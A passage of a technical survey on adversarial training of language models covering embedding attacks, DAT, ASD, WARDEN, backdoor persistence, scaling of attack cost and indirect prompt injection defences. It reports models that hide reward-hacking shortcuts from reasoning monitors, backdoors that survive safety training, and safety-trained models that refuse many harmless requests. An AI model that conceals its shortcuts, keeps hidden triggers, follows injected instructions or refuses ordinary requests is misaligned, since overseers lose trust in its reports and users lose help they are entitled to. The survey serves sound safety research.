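The theorem also does not imply that a larger $\epsilon$ is always better. If $\epsilon$ becomes very large while $W$ stays the same, the formula predicts zero for every question, whatever the examples contain. No attacker can influence such a model, but it is useless, like a chat model that refuses everything. The $O(1)$ term allows for its constant error. The model could also cancel the effect of $\epsilon$ by learning larger embeddings, a shortcut that Miyato and colleagues blocked by normalising the embeddings.

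Fu and Wang used the bound to propose an improvement. Very large singular values increase the numerator and a very small one reduces the denominator, so both make the bound worse. They added a penalty to CAT that pulls the singular values of the embedding matrix towards their average $\bar\sigma$:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2.$$

They tested it on six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, measuring usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model. The results were mixed. For Vicuna 7B, replacing CAT with the penalty raised usefulness from 36.7% to 65.1%, but also raised the success rate of one suffix attack from 12.6% to 16.4%. For Llama 2 7B, the success rate of the same attack fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with almost no change in usefulness. For Llama 3.1 8B, usefulness fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, and robustness improved against two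 attacks but worsened against a third.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the penalty. The runs with the penalty also weighted the safety terms at 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the CAT runs, and a lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to how their training algorithm rescales gradients. A comparison with equal safety weights would show whether the penalty itself helps.

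## Which harmful requests the training covers

An adversarially trained model can fail because the inner search missed the most damaging change to a training request, or because the training set contained nothing like the request a user sends, such as one in another language. Most of the methods in the previous section reduce only the first problem. MixAT also reduces the second by adding paraphrases.

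### Empirical and population robust risk

Let $\hat y$ be a harmful answer, $x$ a prompt that could lead to it, and $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,\hat y)$ the robust loss, here the largest loss over all permitted changes to the embeddings of $x$. The empirical robust risk is the average of this loss over the $n$ training examples. The population robust risk is its expected value over $\tilde q$, the distribution of all prompts and harmful answers in natural language:

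$$R_{\text{emp}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,\hat y_i),\qquad R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim\tilde q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,\hat y)\big].$$

A stronger inner search estimates $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ more accurately, but it does not make the training examples more representative.

The gap between the two risks can be large even when the search works well. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier trained adversarially on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one. On handwritten digits, the same procedure gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training images and new ones, so the gap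 depends heavily on the data.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. In their model, each data point has $d$ coordinates, and the points of two classes scatter around opposite centres. They set the scatter so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to a small constant $\epsilon$, the number of examples required grows roughly with $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ for any learning algorithm. The proof needs only one fixed change per class, which the attacker can choose without seeing the classifier. The same limit therefore applies when the data shift in an unfavourable direction without an attacker, which is closer to what happens when users rephrase a request. Text is nothing like two clouds of points, so the result does not establish how many prompts a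 chat model needs.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues argue that existing methods for chat models neglect this gap. Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates new prompts from harmful answers:

1. Take a harmful answer $\hat y$ to one of the training behaviours.
2. Use a diffusion language model to generate prompts that are likely to come before this answer. A diffusion language model starts with missing tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It can therefore keep the answer fixed and fill in the prompt, which is difficult for a model that writes from left to right.
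3. Generate 1,000 prompts for the behaviour, measure how likely each one makes $\hat y$ under the chat model, and keep the best 16.
4. Run the embedding search of continuous adversarial training from these prompts, and update the chat model with the same toward, away and utility terms.

The search took 20 steps on Llama 3 8B and 40 on Qwen2.5 14B. Hu and colleagues set the limit on the size of the embedding change so high that the search probably never reached it, so the number and length of the steps determined how far the search could go.

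They justify the second step with a bound. Drawing a harmful answer first and then a prompt that leads to it gives the same distribution as drawing the two together. DAT makes one substitution, replacing the true distribution of prompts for a given answer, $q(x\mid\hat y)$, with the diffusion model's distribution, $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)$. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the robust risk after this substitution. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, which a developer can ensure by clipping it. Suppose also that the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over harmful answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The averages of a function with values between $-M$ and $M$ can differ by at most $2M$ times this distance,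 so

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the two risks could differ by 0.4, a fifth of the range of the loss. Hu and colleagues did not measure $\varepsilon$, and it may be much larger than 0.2. Two distributions over long texts can assign most of their probability to different strings even when their samples look alike. If $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, the bound allows a gap of almost $2M$, which is practically no restriction.

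The bound also applies to training on everything the diffusion model might generate, while DAT keeps only the 16 most dangerous prompts per behaviour. This selection moves the training set further from ordinary language. It may well make the model more robust, but the bound does not cover it, so the case for DAT depends on the experiments.

### How much the generated prompts help

Hu and colleagues tested each model with five attacks. Besides the suffix attack and automated rewriting, they tried 1,000 versions of each request with scrambled letters and random capitals, and sampled 1,000 answers to the unaltered request. The fifth attack used 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, with the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered in the last column:

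| Training | Suffix | Rewriting | Random edits | Repeated sampling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with suffix attacks | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
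| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours for models trained with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with continuous training. *MIXAT* had reported a rate below 20% for its own method, using attacks that did not include diffusion prompts.

In the table, continuous training stopped every random edit but almost no diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts without an embedding search had nearly the opposite effect, and only the combination of the two methods resisted both.

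Training on more prompts also helped. As the number per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. Prompt quality mattered at least as much as the number of prompts. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 worst of the 1,000 generated prompts instead of the 16 best, the attack succeeded on 61% of behaviours, more than with a single good prompt per behaviour. The bad prompts rarely led even the original model to the harmful answer, so the model had little to learn from them.

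However, the attack that decides the comparison draws its prompts from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data. The test behaviours were new, but the style of the prompts was not. One can estimate how much of DAT's advantage would remain without this attack. The share of behaviours broken by at least one of the other four must lie between the highest of their individual rates and the sum of all four:

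| Training | Llama 3 8B, other four attacks | Qwen2.5 14B, other four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 13–17% | 14–34% |
| MixAT with suffix attacks | 4–10% | 5–7% |
| DAT | 8–18% | 5–8% |

Without the diffusion prompts, DAT has essentially no advantage over MixAT on either model. It still does better than continuous training on Qwen, but on Llama the ranges overlap. The diffusion prompts expose a real weakness in the older methods, but testing whether DAT covers natural language more widely would require rephrasings from an unrelated source, such as human writers or translations.

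Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) provide some later evidence of this kind in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, where they ran the same five attacks on the released DAT models. Most results were close to the original ones, but their version of automated rewriting was much stronger. It succeeded on 35% of behaviours for Qwen and 38% for Llama, compared with 0% and 8% in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The share of behaviours broken by at least one attack rose to 44% for Qwen and 47% for Llama. The same rewriting attack succeeded on 56% of behaviours for a Llama model with latent adversarial training, so DAT keeps an advantage over that method even without the diffusion prompts. The researchers did not retest MixAT.

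DAT also makes models refuse many harmless requests. The share of harmless XSTest requests answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen. Continuous training also scored 46.4% on Llama. On Qwen, continuous training answered 54.4% and MixAT 38.8%. Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and the number of search steps, and found that DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than continuous training or MixAT at each level of helpfulness. When they tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods, which diffusion prompts broke on at least 75% of behaviours.

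### Giving hard examples more weight

DAT adds requests to the training set. WARDEN, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the set as it is and gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. It starts with equal weights of $1/n$ and lets an adversary move them a limited distance.

An $f$-divergence measures this distance. For weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that add up to one, it is

$$D_f(q)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(nq_i),$$

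where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Equal weights give a distance of zero. Zhang and colleagues use $f(t)=t\log t$, which makes $D_f$ the KL divergence from equal weights. If $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on example $i$, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q:\,D_f(q)\le r}\;\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n q_iL_i-\kappa D_f(q)\Big].$$

The radius $r$ limits how far the weights can move. The small constant $\kappa$ penalises large moves and keeps the calculation stable. If a tenth of the examples are hard and the rest are equally easy, a radius of 0.1 lets the combined weight of the hard ones rise from 10% to about 26%.

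The adversary's best response is to make each weight proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $\tau=\lambda+\kappa$ and $\lambda$ enforces the limit $r$. Substituting these weights gives the logarithmic loss in the previous section. Because $\lambda$ depends on the current losses, WARDEN can either recompute it at every update by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer, or learn it slowly along with the model.

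This choice made a large difference on Mistral 7B with CAPO. The average attack success rate was 20.6% when $\lambda$ was recomputed, 36.9% when it was learned and 53.6% when it stayed fixed at 5. Ordinary averaging gave 44.1%, so reweighting with a badly chosen $\lambda$ was worse than not reweighting at all. A radius of about 0.1 worked best. Larger values made the model less robust, perhaps because a few extreme examples then dominated training.

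With CAT on Mistral, the average attack success rate fell from 10% to just under 6%. With MixAT on Llama 3 8B, it fell from 3.1% to 1.3%, and the share of simple harmless requests answered rose from 90% to 100%. The test had only 40 behaviours, so these drops in success rate amount to a few attacks. With CAPO on Zephyr 7B, recomputing $\lambda$ cut the success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell by less than three points, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

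WARDEN cannot eliminate the gap between empirical and population risk. Its adversary can move weight only between examples in the current training batch, so a phrasing absent from the training set gets no weight at any radius. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. WARDEN changes only how training combines the losses, so a developer could add it to DAT, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only with CAT, CAPO and MixAT.

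### Training recovery from an unsafe beginning

Even if the training data included every harmful request, training the model to give a fixed refusal would not show it what to do once its answer has begun with "Sure, here is".

Ordinary safety training has this weakness too. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that their answers to harmful requests differed mainly in the first few tokens. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they forced the chat model to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, the rest of the answer was harmful 42.1% of the time.

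Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model on 256 harmful requests with refusals. In half of them, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal, so the model learned to break off and refuse. The attack success rate after five forced tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. On one standard set of requests, the success rate of the suffix attack, which the researchers had not trained on, fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. A judge preferred the model's answers on ordinary requests to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. But the harmful beginnings came from a fixed collection, and an attack might lead the model to begin in some other way.

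Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), the method of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses beginnings that the model itself writes under attack. Two copies of the model take part. The student receives an attacked request $\tilde x$ and writes an answer $y$. The teacher is a frozen copy that receives the original request $x$, which it normally refuses. At every position in the student's answer, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token:

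$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part before position $t$, and $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ are the parameters of the student and the teacher. Training lowers this divergence for answers that an automated judge scores as harmful. The divergence is largest where the student assigns high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. In one example, the student began explaining how to stage a violent attack, and at several points the teacher's most likely tokens led back to a refusal.

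A second term applies the same loss to ordinary requests, which both copies see unaltered, to keep the student's behaviour close to what it was before. After each round of training, the student becomes the next teacher, and the researchers attack it again to collect new examples. For Qwen, the collection shrank from 5,784 successful attacks on 99 behaviours to 11 attacks on nine. Each round took about 228,000 attack attempts, so the method loses much of the efficiency gained by searching over embeddings.

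Akhondzadeh and colleagues define the recovery probability $r(x,w)$ as the chance that a model eventually refuses request $x$ after its answer has begun with $w$. They prove that training on fixed answers can leave this probability undetermined. Two models can have the same training loss and almost always refuse at the start, yet one always recovers after "Sure, here is" and the other never does. The proof treats the model's behaviour after each beginning as independent of its behaviour after any other. Real networks share parameters across beginnings, so they may learn to recover without being trained on recovery directly.

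For ASD, the researchers prove a bound on the difference between the student under attack and the teacher on the original request:

$$\big|r_\theta(\tilde x,w)-r_{\theta_0}(x,w)\big|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2},$$

where $K(w)$ is the expected sum of the token divergences over the rest of the answer. If $K(w)$ is 0.02, the two recovery probabilities differ by at most 0.1. But the sum grows with the length of the answer. An average divergence of only 0.01 per token over 256 tokens gives 2.56, and above 2 the bound says nothing. It also helps only if the teacher itself recovers. For Llama, the researchers therefore gave the teacher an extra instruction saying that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

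Direct tests provide evidence that ASD teaches recovery better than DAT on Qwen, but not on Llama. Each model had to continue harmful answers that the original model had begun. On Qwen, DAT's explicit refusals disappeared within eight forced tokens, while the ASD model still often refused. DAT mostly produced loops or stopped abruptly, and only occasionally gave harmful help. On Llama, the ASD and DAT models each gave harmful help 9% of the time after eight tokens, and DAT refused explicitly 16% of the time, compared with 6% for ASD.

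The results against attacks look stronger. The researchers trained on 100 behaviours, tested on 100 others and evaluated all models in the same way:

| Model | Training | Any attack | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| | DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| | ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
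| | Latent | 96% | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| | DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| | ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

This comparison favours ASD. Its Llama model was trained on all five kinds of attack in the test, and its Qwen model on all but repeated sampling. DAT was not trained on automated rewriting or suffix attacks, and rewriting accounts for most of the difference between the two methods. The researchers also chose the Llama model from the seventh round because it had the lowest any-attack rate of those they fully tested. Models from two later rounds had rates of 14% and 16%, still well below DAT's.

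The XSTest results are the main argument against using ASD as it stands. The Qwen model refused or evaded more than two-thirds of the harmless requests. It seems to react to alarming words, since its refusals of questions with a harmless double meaning, such as how to "kill" a computer process, rose from 8% to 68%. It sometimes called a request inappropriate and then answered it anyway. These figures can be compared only within one evaluation, because the original Qwen model answered 84.0% of XSTest here but 74.8% in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

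The loss term for ordinary requests limits over-refusal. After one round on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of XSTest with this term and none of it without. The researchers also tried replacing the self-distillation loss with training on the teacher's written refusals. After one round, at least one attack still succeeded on 51% of behaviours, and the model answered 40.4% of XSTest. After three rounds, these figures fell to 2% and 3.6%. The final ASD model in the table has a better combination of these two measures, but its training also included extra harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related way to limit over-refusal, in which the teacher receives a safety instruction for harmful requests and a helpfulness instruction for harmless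 ones. This method does not train on attacked requests.

The two kinds of training also produce different refusals. When the researchers sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests from the DAT version of Qwen, 99.7% were the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that." Training had made this sentence more likely than in the original model and other refusals much less likely. Nearly all of the ASD model's 100,000 answers differed from one another, and training had made refusals in general more likely.

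## What adversarially trained models do outside the training attacks

Developers who train a model against one set of attacks also hope it will resist attacks that nobody has tried yet. The experiments in the previous two sections provide little evidence about this, because most of them tested models on attacks close to the ones in training. DAT's lead over MixAT, for instance, came from prompts produced by the same kind of generator that had supplied its training data. Better evidence comes from studies in which people looked for new failures after training or researchers deliberately changed the attack.

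### Human attackers and a story filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. They assumed that people can recognise a catastrophic output when they see one but cannot check every output. A developer might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions after release.

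"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then had to block the new sentence if it introduced a physical injury to any character. Unlike the film-review classifiers, which had to withstand a small set of perturbations, this classifier had to work on any story an attacker might write.

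The classifier first trained on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled, then went through three rounds of attack. In the first round, contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would score as safe, which added 1,492 snippets to the training data. Labellers judged only 46% of these injurious, which suggests that even people found the boundary unclear. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904. To compare the rounds, the researchers removed one original snippet for every new one, so that each version of the classifier trained on the same amount of data.

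Before adversarial training, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After all three rounds, they took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it. Training therefore roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but the tool offset most of that increase, since contractors using it against the final classifier took only 6 minutes longer than unaided contractors had taken against the original.

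The remaining failures were also somewhat milder. In a small blind comparison, the original classifier's worst failure was a sentence about a character's only remaining hand, while the final classifier's worst failure implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The mildness of the contractors' examples may therefore be due as much to the contractors as to the classifier.

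An ordinary test did not show this improvement. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. Both missed so few because they blocked any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, a very strict threshold. This also blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets. The strictness did little harm here, because the story model could write another sentence, and people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be far less useful.

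Even two misses in 100,000 snippets would mean about 2,000 in 100 million. The test was also too small to distinguish a classifier that fails at this rate from one that fails half as often. Ziegler and colleagues therefore measured progress mainly by the time needed to find a failure, but that time depends on the skill of the people searching.

### Larger models and the cost of an attack

Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer mistakes without changing the basic situation. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested how size affects robustness in models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tasks involved classification, such as detecting spam, where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded.

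Without adversarial training, a larger model was not reliably safer. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more. A large model that started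 more robust than a small one stayed more robust, but the gap between them did not grow.

The researchers then moved the attack string, a sequence of tokens that had been at the end of the input during training. When it appeared 90% of the way through the input, large models' robustness mostly carried over, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust.

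Models of every size that were trained against a strong attack also became more robust to a weaker one. Training against the weaker attack helped small models a little against the strong one, reducing its success rates from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less. A developer who trains a large model against a weak attack to save money may therefore get little protection from stronger ones.

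To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation $A$ an attacker needs for a success rate of 2% after the developer has spent $D$ on adversarial training. On a logarithmic plot the results lie close to straight lines, which corresponds to

$$A \propto D^{s}.$$

If the developer doubles its computation $D$, the attacker has to multiply its own computation $A$ by $2^s$ to keep the same success rate. With $s=0.5$, for example, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much. The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size in the study, so the attacker's success rate rises if both sides double their computation.

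The lines for larger models lie higher, meaning that an attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. If this trend continues, Howe and colleagues argue, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They extrapolate from one kind of adversarial training, which searched over text. Training that searches over embeddings or activations takes much less compute and might favour the defender more. The slope also doesn't account for how often each side needs the compute, since the developer trains the model once while an attacker may have to repeat the attack for every new request.

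*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a later study of chat models, found that larger models took 20 times as much computation to break with one attack and 2.8 times as much with another, but that the attacks succeeded about equally often across sizes. Part of the increase probably comes from running a bigger model, since an attacker has to query it repeatedly. These results suggest that failures take more computation to find in larger models, but that an attacker with enough computation is not much less likely to find one. They do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, so the question Howe and colleagues raised about large adversarially trained models remains open.

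### When training hides a failure

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that a person or program notices. A model that loses reward for visible failures can improve its score by stopping the behaviour entirely, by stopping it only in situations that training covers, or by removing only the signs that gave it away. The training loss may look the same in all three cases.

Researchers can study this directly in a model with a backdoor, because they know what the hidden behaviour is. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave models backdoors that only a trigger in the prompt would activate (summarised in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, 2025). One trigger, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, was an indication that the year was 2024. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, using examples of good answers, reinforcement learning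 from human feedback (in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers), and adversarial training.

The backdoors could survive all of these methods. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. This might happen if a model misbehaves on its trigger and sometimes on similar prompts. An attack is more likely to find the similar prompts because there are many more of them, and training on them teaches the model to tell them apart from the real trigger. The model then looks safer in every test that lacks the trigger, although the backdoor is still there.

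The experiment shows that a model can behave safely during adversarial training and still have a harmful behaviour that the search missed. It is not evidence that ordinary training creates backdoors, because Hubinger and colleagues planted these on purpose.

Sheshadri and colleagues replied with latent adversarial training, which can sometimes bring out such behaviour without the trigger. They used five models in which other researchers had planted secret trigger phrases. For each model, they compared ordinary preference training with a version that added latent perturbations. In one set of runs, they also trained on guesses at the triggers that a separate team had made. A scoring model that other researchers had trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones then rated the results. Higher scores are safer:

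| Backdoored model | With trigger, preference training | With trigger, latent perturbations added | Without trigger, latent perturbations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −4.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | −4.0 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | −4.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Preference training alone left four of the five models with negative scores when the trigger was present, even with the guesses. Adding latent perturbations raised every score above zero. The trigger then changed the score by less than one point in four models, but it still lowered model 4's score by more than three points, so some of the backdoor's effect remained.

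Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues posed goes further than their evidence. They did not test the models from the original experiment, and all their own models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew roughly which behaviour to look for and had a collection of harmful text to help them find it. A developer who does not know what hidden behaviour a model might have would lack such a target. Latent perturbations are still a promising way to look for behaviours that a developer can describe.

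Training can also hide a failure that nobody introduced on purpose. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a mistake in the grading program.

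Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of how many more shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

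Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. When Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and was not used for any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

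The run was not adversarial training, because it included no search for damaging inputs. But the same risk arises whenever a judge sees only part of a model's behaviour, and some current models have considerable control over what a judge would read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

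### Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

Adversarial training is used in practice on models that read email, browse the web and operate software for their users. Such a model has to treat a web page or an email as information, but it may follow instructions that appear in the text. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instruction in material the model will later read, rather than giving it to the model directly.

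Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this problem. Forwarding an email is a reasonable request, and following it is wrong here only because it comes from the sender of an email instead of the user. Current models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

Researchers can state the specification precisely. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the model $M$ receives a user's request $u$, private data $d$ and the attacker's text $a$. Let $c(d)$ be the command that would send the private data to the attacker. The model violates the specification if its output contains $c(d)$, and a program can check this without judging whether an answer is harmful.

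The attacker does not know the user's request or the private data in advance. Shi and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore measure how well a single text works across many users:

$$\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\Big[\mathbf 1\{M(u,d,a)\text{ contains }c(d)\}\Big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The standard objective for adversarial training reverses the two operations, which gives a figure at least as high because the attacker can write a different text for every user. Shi and colleagues chose a single text because an attacker could prepare it with little effort and send it to many people. A low result for a single text is therefore less reassuring for someone an attacker has singled out.

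Google DeepMind used adversarial training to make Gemini 2.5 more resistant to such instructions. Shi and colleagues report that this training can make models harder to attack without noticeably reducing their ability on other tasks. This is a better outcome than in the previous sections, where many of the small chat models began to refuse harmless requests. The task may explain part of the difference, because a model that notices a hidden instruction can ignore it and still do what the user wants, such as summarise the email.

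Shi and colleagues found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. A weak model, however, may resist an attack only because it cannot carry out the attacker's command, which should not be counted as security.

Recent models from Anthropic show clear improvement. The Decoder reports that in a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. In a separate set of 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

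In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as an agent, the largest gains over Opus 4.8 were on prompt injection. In September 2026 the company reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without its usual additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Resisting instructions planted by a third party and refusing a user's harmful requests are separate specifications, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

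These before-and-after figures compare models that differ in size, data and training. They show that the newer models resist the tested attacks better, but not how much of the improvement comes from adversarial training. To measure that, a laboratory would have to publish results for the same model trained with and without adversarial training.

Defences often perform worse once attackers adapt to them, so a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve. Shi and colleagues found that many defences did well on their fixed test but failed after small changes to the attacks. They now run adaptive attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini.

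The number of attempts and the environment the model runs in can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

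If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so about a fifth of the cases withstood every attempt, while others failed easily. An average over single attempts does not show this difference. For a company whose assistant reads thousands of messages from strangers, the rate after many attempts matters more, and a reported rate of 0% means little without a description of the test setting.

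Shi and colleagues consider adversarial training an insufficient defence on its own, because nobody can list all the possible attacks. They say it mostly makes attacks harder and more expensive. They recommend further protection in the application around the model and in the systems that run the model. For example, an application could ask the user to confirm before it sends private data to a new address, which would help even if the model had followed the attacker's instruction. They also say that formal guarantees about the worst case exist only for small models in toy settings.

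## Word embeddings and text classifiers with proven robustness

Most language models with formal worst-case guarantees are small text classifiers, and their specifications cover typos or swapped words. Researchers either remove the differences between similar words before the text reaches the model, or calculate how much those differences can change the model's output.

### Giving similar words the same code

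If a model receives "film" and "movie" as the same symbol, an attacker gains nothing by swapping them. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) builds a general defence on this idea. A function $\alpha$ replaces every word with a code, and a model $g$ predicts from the codes, so the system computes $g(\alpha(x))$. Developers train $g$ in the ordinary way on encoded text. Because the protection comes from $\alpha$, $g$ can be a transformer such as BERT, and the same $\alpha$ works for different tasks.

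Jones and colleagues used this method against typos. An attacker could make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions, and a sentence from their film reviews has $10^{97}$ on average.

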